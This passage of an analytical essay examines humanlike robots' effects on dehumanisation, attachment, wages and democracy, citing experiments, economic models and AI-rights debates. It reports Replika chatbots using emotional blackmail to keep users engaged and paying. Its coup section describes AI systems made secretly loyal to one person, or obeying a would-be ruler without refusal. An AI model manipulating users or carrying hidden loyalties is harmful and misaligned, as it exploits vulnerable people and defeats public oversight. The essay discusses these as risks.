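Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, came closer to testing Kuhns's prediction. They asked whether a machine that seems to have feelings makes people see less humanity in one another. Their theory is based on how people judge a category by its examples. For instance, people trust politicians in general less after thinking about one involved in a scandal. A robot that seems to have something like a human mind may influence people's idea of humans in the same way. Because people still think the robot has less of a mind than a person does, it would lower their view of humans.

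In their first experiment, 195 people watched a short video of Atlas, a two-legged robot. Half saw it dance to music, which the researchers expected to suggest feelings, and the other half saw it run and jump over obstacles. Both groups read the same description of a search-and-rescue robot, then rated three proposals that would make life worse for workers: meal-replacement shakes instead of proper meals, tiny capsule rooms to sleep in, and wristbands to track every movement in a warehouse.

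Those who had seen the dance supported the proposals more than those who had seen the obstacle course, averaging 3.04 against 2.64 on a seven-point scale, though on average neither group liked them. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the dance would be more supportive than a randomly chosen viewer of the obstacle course about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the video made no difference. For the wristbands alone, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The dance seems to have made people slightly more willing to see workers treated as machines, but the two groups expressed about equally favourable attitudes towards humans in general.

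The second experiment, with 451 people, measured dehumanisation directly by asking participants to rate humans on statements such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Again, those who had seen the robot dance gave more dehumanising answers than those who had seen it jump, with an effect size of 0.32. But the result reversed among the half of participants who were told that the robot could also see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. In that group, those who had seen the robot dance saw more humanity in others. Kim and McGill argue that people no longer treat a machine with such alien powers as an example of something human, so they contrast themselves with it.

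The researchers registered their plans in advance and found similar results with other products. In one study, around 200 people read about a mirror for home exercise. Those whose description stressed its encouraging messages were more supportive of poor working conditions than those who read about its accurate measurements, with an effect size of 0.40. The *Methodological Details Appendix* summarises another supplementary study, in which people who read about a product's emotional features were more likely to choose an Amazon gift card. The researchers linked this choice statistically to a more mechanical view of people. According to Kim and McGill, machines that seemed clever but had no social or emotional skills did not produce the effect.

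These results slightly support Kuhns's conclusion but give almost no support to his reasoning. Atlas is humanoid but has no human face, and a mirror has no body at all. Nobody mistook either for a person. The researchers varied the appearance of emotion, which depends on behaviour and which a chatbot can produce as well as a robot can. A lifelike face might strengthen the effect by making the emotion more believable, but these two experiments can't show that.

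The reversal is a particular problem for Kuhns because he predicts robots with amplified senses and abilities beyond those of humans. In the second experiment, it was the robot with amplified senses whose apparent emotion raised people's view of humanity, which is closer to the hope on his last page than to his fear about Gresham's law. The effect depended on participants knowing about the senses, so a robot with hidden X-ray vision would presumably not produce it. *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), an article from the London School of Economics, where Kim works, accordingly advises companies to stress what AI can do that humans can't and to remind customers when they are dealing with a real person. The finding is also an argument for marking robots visibly.

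Other studies have examined parts of the process by which humanlike machines might lead to the mistreatment of workers. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports four studies in which people who more readily saw human traits in objects also tended to dehumanise other people. Much of that evidence is correlational, and a third factor, such as loneliness, could explain both tendencies. Stanley and Kay (2024), in *Dissociations between animalistic and mechanistic dehumanization in the context of labor exploitation*, studied the later step in experiments with a total of 5,923 participants. People objected less to the exploitation of workers whom they saw as lacking emotion and warmth.

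The chain is plausible, and it matters for anyone who works beside a friendly machine, but the measured effects are small. A shift of less than half a point on a seven-point scale is far from the collapse of trust that Dennett thought could end civilisation. Kim and McGill's participants also answered their questions shortly after a single video or description. With daily contact, the effect could accumulate, or people could get used to the machines and stop comparing themselves with them.

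### Attachment

People can become attached to machines that barely resemble a person. Babel and colleagues recall that people have cared obsessively for Tamagotchis, the egg-shaped electronic pets of the 1990s, and have mourned robot dogs. Arnold and Scheutz mention military funerals for robots. Bomb-disposal teams have preferred repairing a damaged robot to replacing it, even though the machine looked nothing like a person and a human was steering it.

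That preference for repair shows that people become attached to a particular robot. Arnold and Scheutz expect that some owners will not find another working robot as good as the one that went through special times with them. A robot needs to remember past conversations to seem like a companion, and those memories make it hard to replace. Its maker can copy them into a new body, but the owner may not accept the result as the same friend. Owners may also be upset to see many robots like their own. In the film *Her*, a man in love with an operating system is dismayed to learn that it has thousands of other relationships. Someone who saw her companion's face on forty machines in a showroom might feel the same way.

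Companies have already used software to imitate the dead. Kuhns tells the story of Eugenia Kuyda, an entrepreneur whose friend was killed in a traffic accident in 2015. She trained a chatbot on more than 10,000 of his text messages and found the imitation close enough to comfort her. She later launched Replika, which lets people design their own chatbot companions. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that talks for decades to an AI trained on the diaries and videos of a dead grandmother, until her great-grandchildren regard it as an ancestor to whom they owe something. A robot with the grandmother's face would make the imitation more vivid. It would also give the company that maintained the robot considerable power over the family when the contract came up for renewal.

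This power is the most serious danger in artificial companionship, and it has already appeared in software. According to Babel and colleagues, researchers have recorded Replika chatbots using emotional blackmail to keep people talking and persuading them to pay for upgrades. Leibo and colleagues think that persistent companions carry the greatest risk of exploitation, because their designers intend them to create a bond over many conversations. A human friend can also exploit affection, but seldom works for a company that profits from it. A robot would add touch and a constant presence in the home, and an owner who had spent 170,000 yuan on it would find it harder to give up than an app. But an app can reach millions of people who will be unable to afford such a robot for years.

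The case for companion robots begins with people who have nobody else. A widow who talks to a robot in the evening may have no human company available, in which case the robot is more fairly compared with television. Kuhns quotes Dan Vahaba of the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences, who wrote in 2023 that a growing body of research suggests companion robots can reduce stress and loneliness and help older people stay healthy and active at home. Kim and McGill cite evidence that people may open up to an AI therapist at least as much as to a human one. People who are ashamed of a problem may find it easier to tell a machine, provided its maker keeps the conversation private.

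These benefits are a reason to build companions, but not necessarily to make them look human. Kuhns's own examples include a fluffy robot duck designed for children with cancer to cuddle, and he accepts that it doesn't need a human form. Kahn et al. (2007) presume that a humanlike appearance and manner would make communication easier in many situations, but they also observe that an old person may not want a robot with a human face to watch while it helps them to the bathroom. A plain machine preserves some privacy because it doesn't seem like a person.

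Companionship may be harder to separate from pretence. Babel and colleagues think that most robots should be open about being machines, but they acknowledge research that casts doubt on whether such robots can still be effective companions or tutors. If the comfort depends on the illusion, a designer has to choose between honesty and a lonely person's well-being. Adults who know what they have bought can reasonably make that choice for themselves. Making it for somebody with dementia is much harder to justify, because they may not remember from one day to the next that their companion is a robot.

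Most of the evidence on these questions comes from chatbots or short laboratory meetings, and very little comes from living with humanlike robots. Deliveries of the U1 have only just begun, so hardly any household can have lived with one for long. A useful trial would place humanlike robots, plain robots and chatbots with comparable groups of people for a year or more, and record both how lonely the participants felt and how often other people visited them. The robots UBTECH plans to give to old people whose children have left home could do a lot of good if the children keep visiting as before. But if the children visit less because their parents now have company, the parents may report feeling less lonely even though they have lost visits they would not have chosen to give up.

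## What would robots that can do human work do to wages and ownership?

A robot that can do a person's job can lower pay even for workers who never encounter one. An employer who can run a robot for $6 an hour has little reason to pay a person $16 for the same work, whatever the robot looks like. The size of the harm depends on how much robots cost to use and who owns them.

### How a robot's cost limits a wage

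Suppose that a robot is a full substitute for a worker, meaning that it can do the whole job and the employer doesn't care which of them does it. If the worker asks for more than the robot costs for the same output, the employer saves money by using the robot. The robot's cost is therefore the most that the worker can earn. Per hour of human work, this cap is

(P ÷ T + M) ÷ (H × q)

where P is the robot's price, T the number of years it lasts, M its yearly upkeep, H the hours it works in a year, and q its productivity relative to a person's.

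A $20,000 robot that lasts three years costs about $6,700 a year, or $11,700 with $5,000 of annual upkeep. If it works 4,000 hours a year, roughly as much as two full-time workers, the cap on wages is about $2.90 an hour. If it works at half a person's pace, the employer needs two robot-hours to replace each human hour, and the cap rises to $5.80. The $20,000 price is only an illustration, but UBTECH hopes to build humanoids for less than that by 2030, according to Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site. Virginia's farmers had to pay foreign seasonal workers at least $15.81 an hour in 2024. *Human vs. Teleoperated Robots in Vineyard Management* (2025) uses that wage for human labor when comparing it with robots.

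The purchase price may be less than half of what a humanoid robot costs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, note that about two-thirds of the cost of an industrial robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it. If the same were true of humanoids, a $20,000 robot would need another $40,000 of services. The table shows the effect of adding service costs for that robot and for one at about $70,000, the price of UBTECH's industrial Walker. It keeps the other assumptions the same, so it may count some maintenance twice.

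| Robot | Cap at equal productivity | Cap at half productivity |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2.90 | $5.80 |
| $20,000 plus services | $6.25 | $12.50 |
| $70,000 | $7.10 | $14.20 |
| $70,000 plus services | $18.75 | $37.50 |

Mistakes also add to the cost. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds a risk term to both sides of the employer's comparison, so an unreliable machine has to be cheaper than a reliable worker by the cost of its extra failures. In a trial at a Siemens factory in Germany, a humanoid handled about 60 containers an hour and completed over 90 per cent of its tasks, according to Banker's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026). If six containers an hour went wrong, and a worker on the Virginian wage took two minutes to fix each one, the failures would cost about $3.20 an hour, which is more than the cheapest robot in the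 table costs to run.

The cap also applies only if employers can get as many robots as they want. While robots are scarce, buyers will bid up the price until a robot costs about as much as the worker it would replace, and the maker will keep the difference between that price and the cost of production. Mass production lowers the cap. A minimum wage could hold pay above it, but employers would then have a reason to cut jobs instead.

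Some workers would gain. In the model from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whose skills AI needs earn more as spending on AI takes up a larger share of output, if output stays the same. Workers whom AI can replace earn no more than the price of the AI while the economy is changing over to it. A robot technician might belong to the first group and a warehouse packer to the second, and retraining the packer would take time.

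Ownership determines who receives the savings. On the figures above, a $20,000 robot as productive as a person would each year do $63,000 worth of work at Virginia's farm wage and cost its owner less than $12,000. The owner would keep the difference at first. If competitors bought the same robots, they would undercut one another and pass much of the saving to customers. But if a single company controlled the software that every robot needed, it could charge a fee that took most of the gain. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, expect a divide between people who can afford a fleet of robots and people who have to rent them. They think control of robots may bring unusually large returns because human strength still limits essential work such as growing food and building shelter.

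### The Turing Trap

A worker's bargaining power depends on how badly the employer needs them. The Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that machines that let people do new things preserve this power, because the employer still needs those people and they can insist on a share of the gains, but machines that copy what people already do let the employer manage without them. Wealth and power may then collect among those who control the machines, leaving everyone else with no way to improve their position. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap. A government could tax the owners and share out the money, but the recipients would depend on the goodwill of people who no longer needed them.

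Brynjolfsson uses "human-like" AI to mean machines with human abilities, whatever they look like. He argues that an employer can't own what an experienced worker knows, but can own the same knowledge once a machine has learned it. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026) describes veteran chemical plant workers who can tell what is happening inside a machine from its noise or vibration, a skill robots have yet to learn. If one robot learned it, its maker could copy the skill into thousands of others, and veterans everywhere would lose their advantage at about the same time.

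Brynjolfsson also argues that American tax law favours replacing workers with machines. In 2021 the top federal tax rate was 37 per cent on wages but 20 per cent on long-term capital gains, and a business with no employees pays no payroll tax. A robot can therefore cost a company less than a person even when the robot is no more efficient.

Hyundai's workers in South Korea are already bargaining over humanoids. The company plans to use Atlas, the robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in production from 2028. In January 2026 the union warned of "employment shocks" and told the company that no robot would enter the workplace without its agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). Asia Business Daily quotes the union on the cost difference that could cap wages: three workers cost 300 million won a year, while a robot, once bought,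 costs only its maintenance.

The union began a partial strike on 15 July. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) carries a report calling it the first strike in the car industry to halt a plant over humanoids. Humanoid.guide's *Hyundai Atlas strike puts humanoid deployment into labor talks* describes four-hour daily stoppages as part of wider labour negotiations. The strikers could disrupt production because Hyundai still needs them to build cars. If they waited until robots could run the line, a strike would cost the company much less.

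Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that it is often hard to say whether a particular machine replaces people or complements them. He uses the bulldozer as an example of a machine that makes a worker more valuable. It makes the driver more valuable, but it also does the work of a gang of men with shovels. Similarly, a robot that lifts patients could complement nurses or replace them, depending on whether the hospital uses it to improve care or to cut staff. The Turing Trap therefore depends on how employers use robots as well as on what engineers design.

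### What industrial robots did to wages

The best-known estimates of how robots affect wages come from machines that look nothing like people, such as the programmable arms that weld and paint cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied their effect in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They couldn't simply compare regions that bought many robots with regions that bought few, because a region might buy robots for reasons that also affect its wages, such as a labour dispute.

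They divided the country into commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They measured each zone's exposure to robots using the number of people who had worked there in each of 19 industries before robots spread, and how fast robots had spread through those industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots. A zone with many car workers counted as highly exposed, whether or not its own factories had bought robots. Using European figures made them less likely to mistake a purely American problem for an effect of robots.

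One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points in the affected zone, and wages by 0.77 per cent. After allowing for other regions' gains from cheaper goods and profits, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the national employment share fell by 0.2 points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 per cent. The result is fairly convincing because the exposed zones had not followed a different trend between 1970 and 1990, and other investment in information technology had no such effect. However, a shock that hit the same industries in both Europe and America could still distort it.

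These estimates don't apply directly to humanoids. A humanoid that works 4,000 hours a year at half a person's pace does the work of only one full-time employee, so it would probably displace fewer people than a fast welding arm. But it could work in many more places. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) points out that industrial robots affect the roughly 7.5 per cent of workers who are in manufacturing, while capable legged robots could compete in services, which employ about 80 per cent of the workforce in some rich countries. Even so, the damage would take time to build up. IDC forecasts shipments of 750,000 humanoids in 2030, or about one for every 4,700 workers in the world. If each had the same effect as an industrial robot, that year's shipments would reduce wages by less than 0.1 per cent.

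Other evidence suggests that automation raises pay overall. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite a study of several countries by Graetz and Michaels, who found that industrial robots increased productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses data from twelve rich countries to explain how wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. The smaller share lowers pay, but the higher output that comes with it can raise pay by more. For example, workers whose share fell from 60 to 55 per cent would still earn more if total income grew enough.

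Much of the growth in output has come from new kinds of work. Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free pottery, but no modern medicine. He cites an estimate that 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The market value of an hour of human labour has risen more than tenfold since 1820.

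People took those new jobs because no machine could do them. A loom can only weave, but a general-purpose robot could perhaps learn an electrician's work, and it could then compete for new jobs as soon as they appeared. So the historical record is good evidence about the effects of robots that do a few tasks, but much weaker evidence about robots that can learn any task.

### If machines could do all essential work

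Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, using machinery where the work is physical, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests food, energy and logistics as examples. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is supplementary, meaning that people value it but growth doesn't depend on it.

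In the long run, machines do all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. A person who does such work then earns

wage = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to replicate the most demanding work that the person can do, and A is the output that each unit of computing power yields. This is the same kind of cap as before, with computing power in place of a robot's price. People in supplementary jobs that machines have left alone earn less than their cap, because otherwise it would pay somebody to automate them.

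Labour's share of income shrinks even if nobody takes a pay cut. Suppose all the workers together are worth 100 units of computing power and machines supply another 100. Workers then receive half of all income. If machines later supply 9,900 units and each unit still earns the same amount, workers earn what they did before but receive only 1 per cent of the total. Nearly all the rest goes to whoever owns the computers. Restrepo suggests taxing these gains to pay everybody a basic income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land.

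More surprisingly, Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before any automation. Any group of them could set up a zone without the new machines and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. Some workers could still lose heavily, because the result applies only to workers' total earnings. Restrepo also acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone needs another scarce resource, such as land or energy, because it would have to outbid the machines' owners for it. He expects machines to ease these shortages too.

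Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, while today's workers would start from an economy that has already automated part of its work. They also doubt that workers would still be paid the value of what they produce if AI company owners gained overwhelming political power. This objection is serious because Restrepo's proof relies on competitive markets, which those owners might no longer have to accept.

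The speed of the change would matter to people who already have jobs. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually if computing power is the scarce input, but can drop suddenly if automation is waiting on better software. Robots could bring both kinds of change, because factories would need years to build millions of them, but a software update could then teach them all a new trade overnight.

The end state seems distant on Restrepo's own figures. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and, using a 2023 estimate, all the world's computers at about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. The gap would close much sooner if software could do people's work with far less computation than a brain uses, which may well be possible for many jobs.

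### How well humanoids work in 2026

Humanoid robots cannot yet fully replace workers, even in the simple factory jobs that companies have chosen for them. In January, UBTECH said its Walker S2 was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026) reports that this figure applied only to certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. At $70,000, such a robot would cost between $14 and $24 for each hour of human work it replaced, excluding installation. It might just compete with a farm worker in Virginia on the most favourable assumptions, but hardly at all with a Chinese factory worker.

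UBTECH wants to reach 80 per cent by 2027. An analyst quoted by Infostart thinks this could be enough, because robots need no breaks or holidays. BMW, which is testing a robot from the American company Figure at its plant in South Carolina, admitted in August that humanoids were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

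Some results on single, repetitive tasks are much better. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes the G2, an industrial robot that cut the time for tapping a hole in a seat-belt part from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. In another trial, its maker says, it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. But ordinary machinery can often do a task that never changes for less money. Ben Armstrong of MIT, quoted by Carscoops, says humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem".

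Manufacturers' claims about costs need checking against their claims about speed. Aitu, a Chinese company, makes a robot that feeds cloth to sewing machines. In June its chief executive said the robot was only 20 to 30 per cent as efficient as a worker, and at a trade fair it took ten seconds to lift a piece of fabric onto a table. In July the company estimated that the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year at a quarter of a person's pace does half of one full-time job. To pay for itself in 18 months, its price and upkeep would have to total less than nine months of a worker's pay. That is possible if the robot is very cheap or runs almost without stopping, but Aitu would need to show which of these is true.

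Most of the data needed to answer such questions is missing. Kiến Thức reports that UBTECH has not fully published how long its robots run without stopping, how often people have to step in, how much maintenance costs or how soon a robot pays for itself. Reporters from 潮新闻 asked several manufacturers to let them watch humanoids at work. All of them refused, usually saying the robots had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment.

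Homes are harder for robots than factories because no two are alike. Figure says its robots completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes they had never encountered (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks included making beds and folding towels, and only finishing the whole task counted as success. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9 per cent. That is a big improvement, but failing nearly half the time is probably still too unreliable for paid cleaning work.

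Adoption is therefore likely to be gradual at first. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that companies would test robots on individual processes from 2026 to 2028 and begin to coordinate them across several tasks between 2028 and 2030. He added that far more garment workers retire or leave each year than robots replace. Robots that fill vacancies put nobody out of work, but they can still hold down wages, because a factory short of staff would otherwise have to raise pay.

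### Would a human face make any difference?

A robot with a plain metal face would do almost all of this damage. None of the estimates or models includes a term for appearance. A human body plan may help a robot fit into buildings and use tools designed for people, but that is disputed. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, and Renault has introduced one without a head. Wage losses are therefore a reason to worry about capable robots, but only a weak reason to worry about humanlike ones in particular.

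AI without a body may affect office workers first. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists translation, customer service, document review and software development among the work that AI can already do in part or in full. Copying a program is also much cheaper than building a robot body, so the wage cap could fall much faster for a translator than for a plumber.

Appearance matters in jobs where customers pay partly for human company. Restrepo expects people to keep doing hospitality work and live performance, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power could replace athletes, because spectators care about human struggle. Hotel guests who would refuse to deal with a metal robot might accept a lifelike one. A robot that couldn't be told apart from a person could even take work from people whose customers insisted on a human, if the employer lied about it. Receptionists, hosts and paid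 companions therefore have a particular reason to fear humanlike robots. Warehouse packers, whom customers never see, would lose just as much to a machine that didn't look human.

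## Could mass-produced artificial people undermine democracy?

Citizens have power over a government partly because it needs them. Their votes keep it in office, and some of them serve as the soldiers, police and clerks who carry out its orders. Artificial people could weaken that power by voting, by replacing soldiers and officials, or, as Dennett feared, by misleading human voters. Machine voters are the most distant of these dangers, while fake people already spread propaganda online.

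### Votes that can be copied

No country lets machines vote. Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in 2017 that it had made the robot Sophia a citizen, but this was apparently for publicity, and the country has no national elections.

The question becomes serious only if some machines come to deserve the same rights as people. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider this possibility for machine minds that may have experiences and desires and can reason for themselves, with or without a body. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly, so digital minds could outnumber humans well within a human lifetime. If each had a vote, they would control taxes, benefits and property law.

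A company could produce thousands of adult minds in an afternoon, all with opinions it had chosen. Human parents also produce voters, but a child takes about 18 years to reach voting age and may well support a different party than they do.

Suppose the law gives every robot a vote and a candidate is losing by 200,000 votes. A rich supporter could overturn the result with just over 200,000 new robots, which would cost about $4 billion at $20,000 each. Some elections would be much cheaper to overturn. In 2020, Joe Biden would have had no majority in the electoral college without Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, which he won by about 43,000 votes in total. That many robots would cost about $860 million.

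If software persons could vote without bodies, running 200,000 of them for the month of the election, at $10 a month each, would cost $2 million, or one two-thousandth as much as the robots. Their owner could create them just before the registration deadline and delete them after the count.

The price of a robot is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the owner could put it to work between elections. A $20,000 robot as productive as a person could earn back its price within months, after which its vote would cost the owner nothing. The time needed to build the robots is a better safeguard. The 200,000 robots in the example would be more than a quarter of all the humanoids IDC expects makers to ship in 2030, so other parties would probably notice the order and have time to change the law.

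In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either give up one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. Their earlier paper suggests that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. If a woman made nine copies of herself, she and each copy would then have a tenth of a vote, so making more copies would not add votes.

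Shulman and Bostrom test whether such rules are fair by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same powers. If parents could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would probably limit births. A society could therefore limit copying without holding machines in contempt.

Vote-sharing works best when the copies are recent. After thirty years, the woman's copies might have different jobs and politics, and a tenth of a vote each would seem unfair after a life of paying taxes. Vote-sharing also doesn't cover newly designed minds that aren't copies of any voter. A law could give such minds no vote, but that would deny equal treatment to a machine with a good claim to it because of how the machine was made.

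Even counting the voters could be difficult. Schwitzgebel (2026) points out in *Strange Intelligence* that individual rights presuppose stable, countable persons, and imagines AI persons that divide and merge at will. Robot bodies are easy to count, but one program in a data centre might run 200,000 of them, and it is unclear whether that program would deserve one vote or 200,000.

The danger from copyable voters depends almost entirely on how many there are, rather than how human they look, because a faceless robot could cast a ballot as well as a lifelike one. Existing voters can avoid this danger as long as they control the law, because no machine can vote until humans allow it.

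### Machines that might be persons

Humans might give machines votes because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that the machines are persons. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that some possible machines would deserve the same moral consideration as humans. Two beings can deserve different treatment only if they differ in some relevant way, and the paper holds that a machine could in principle be built that has no relevant difference from a human. Being made of silicon or having been made by somebody wouldn't be enough of a difference.

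That argument leaves open whether a particular machine is a person. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, expects engineers to build machines that might be conscious before scientists agree on what consciousness requires. Such a machine would have experiences like a human's according to some theories and be no more conscious than a toaster according to others. He calls its personhood "debatable" if both views are reasonable.

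If such machines were persons, a society that refused them rights would be keeping slaves and killing people, perhaps by the million. But granting rights to machines that were not persons would mean sacrificing humans for nothing. Schwitzgebel imagines a fire in which rescuers can reach either five humans or six robots. Rescuers who treated the robots as equals would have to let the humans die. Equal rights would also make it harder to switch off a dangerous machine, and would presumably include the vote.

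Schwitzgebel argues against refusing rights to a machine just because it is only 15 per cent likely to be a person. He says deleting it to save $10 a month would be like rolling a die to win a month of films, with a bystander killed if it landed on one, a risk few people would take.

One compromise is to scale a machine's rights to the probability that it is a person. *Debatable AI Persons* considers machines with a 15 per cent chance of being people. A rescuer choosing between one human and a group of these machines would save the machines only if there were at least seven. Each machine would have 15 per cent of a vote, and somebody who robbed it might face 15 per cent of the normal penalty, so many thieves would still make a profit after being punished.

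Fractional votes would do little to stop someone from buying an election. If each machine had 15 per cent of a vote, the supporter in the earlier example would need about 1.33 million machines. Robots would cost almost $27 billion, which would put off nearly everybody, but software would cost only about $13 million a month. Copying can lower the price of a vote almost without limit, so it can outweigh the fixed increase caused by fractional voting.

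The essay favors "patchy" rights, which means full rights in some matters and none in others. A machine might have freedom of speech and protection from assault but no right to vote or reproduce, because the threat to everybody else comes from combining easy reproduction with voting. This seems the most workable compromise, though it would still make the machines second-class citizens if they turned out to be persons.

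Schwitzgebel would rather avoid the dilemma. He and Garza propose that nobody build a machine whose claim to human rights is unclear. Engineers could still build machines that are clearly tools, or that are clearly persons and receive full rights. He admits that the proposal could rule out some of the most advanced AI projects and would need nearly every large company and government to agree.

Others doubt that consciousness should decide the matter. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's view that people count as full members of society because they have a sense of justice and a conception of what is good for them. They argue that neither ability requires feelings. In their view, present AI systems lack these abilities but future ones might have them, and simply extending human rights to those systems would not work. People could therefore still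 disagree about who should vote even if scientists worked out which AI systems are conscious.

A human appearance matters here because it may influence voters more than philosophical arguments do. Schwitzgebel describes a robot that patrols a shopping centre, remembers customers and begs for help when a vandal attacks it. Almost all experts would agree that it felt nothing, but he expects some customers to believe otherwise and eventually campaign for its rights. In one survey he cites, a large majority of Americans and Canadians under 30 thought that robots might some day really feel pleasure and pain.

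Stein (2024), in *The Personhood Conferral Problem*, regards that mistake as a catastrophic risk in itself. His example is a lifelike robot that works as a family's nanny and tutor until the children prefer it to any human. He worries less about elections than about children who never learn from other people how to hold someone responsible for what they say. But he also claims, with far more certainty than the disagreement over consciousness seems to allow, that no machine, however complex, could ever be a person. If he is wrong, following his advice leads to the first half of Schwitzgebel's dilemma.

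The dispute over AI rights could also divide a country before any machine can vote. *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict?* treats this division as a separate danger from granting too many rights or too few. The Brookings commentary *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) argues that it is too early to devote important resources to the subject while AI is already causing other harms, such as bias and disinformation. That is a fair point about budgets, but a rule against creating machines whose personhood is in doubt is only useful if a government adopts it before they exist.

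### The case against legal personhood

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks that engineers should not build machines that have a claim to be persons, and that the law should not treat machines as persons. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that people are responsible for what robots do because people design robots, own them and choose their goals. By "slaves" she meant servants that are not persons. She thought that calling robots persons would divert concern from humans who need it.

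*Of, For, and By the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) also argues that a company could shield itself by assigning its debts and blame to an artificial person. A court could order the robot to pay, but the robot might own nothing.

Bryson's position is strongest for the machines that exist now, since a company that sells a delivery robot should pay when the robot breaks someone's leg. It is weaker for machines without an owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to rent its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If it then harms someone, there is nobody to sue. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which gives a ship a kind of legal personality but no right to vote. If the ship's owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to compensate the victims.

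Corporations are legal persons that can own property and sign contracts but cannot vote. A country could likewise give robots legal personhood, letting them hold bank accounts, without giving them the right to vote. The risk is that personhood may lead to voting rights. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, observes that supporters of the idea often present it as the next step in a long expansion of rights, and sometimes compare it to the emancipation of slaves.

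Several American states have tried to close off that path. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah forbade its public bodies to recognise AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather or astronomical objects as legal persons. Judging by those lists, the legislators were probably thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of rivers as about robots. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 concentrates on AI, and would declare all AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from marrying, owning property or running companies.

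These laws make it less likely that anybody will soon win an election by mass-producing robot voters. But a later legislature can repeal them, and no statute can determine whether a machine feels pain. Idaho and Utah have also chosen to risk wronging any future machines that have a strong claim to personhood.

### Soldiers who never refuse

Robots wouldn't need rights to help someone take power by force. Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Communist hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

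Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, that AI could remove a safeguard against coups. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and technical experts. If machines could do all their work, a few people could seize power without persuading anybody else to join them.

The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with machines that openly obey only him. The developers of an AI system could make it secretly loyal to someone, so that it served the public faithfully until that person called on it. Or a small group, perhaps inside an AI company, could keep the most capable systems for its own use and gain an overwhelming advantage in planning, weapons design or hacking.

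Much of this argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts, so the danger it describes is close to that from superintelligence. Robots of roughly human ability would supply only part of what a coup needs, mainly guards, soldiers and clerks. But a ruler would only have to replace the people who might refuse. If he needed 30,000 police to hold a capital and could count on 20,000, robots would have to replace only the other 10,000.

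Copying makes the loss of this safeguard worse. Suppose that a coup requires 100 army units to obey, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them obey is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent. If the same program controls all 100 units, there is in effect only one decision, and the probability that all of them obey is 95 per cent. Real soldiers don't decide independently, because they watch what other units do, but that often helps a refusal to spread.

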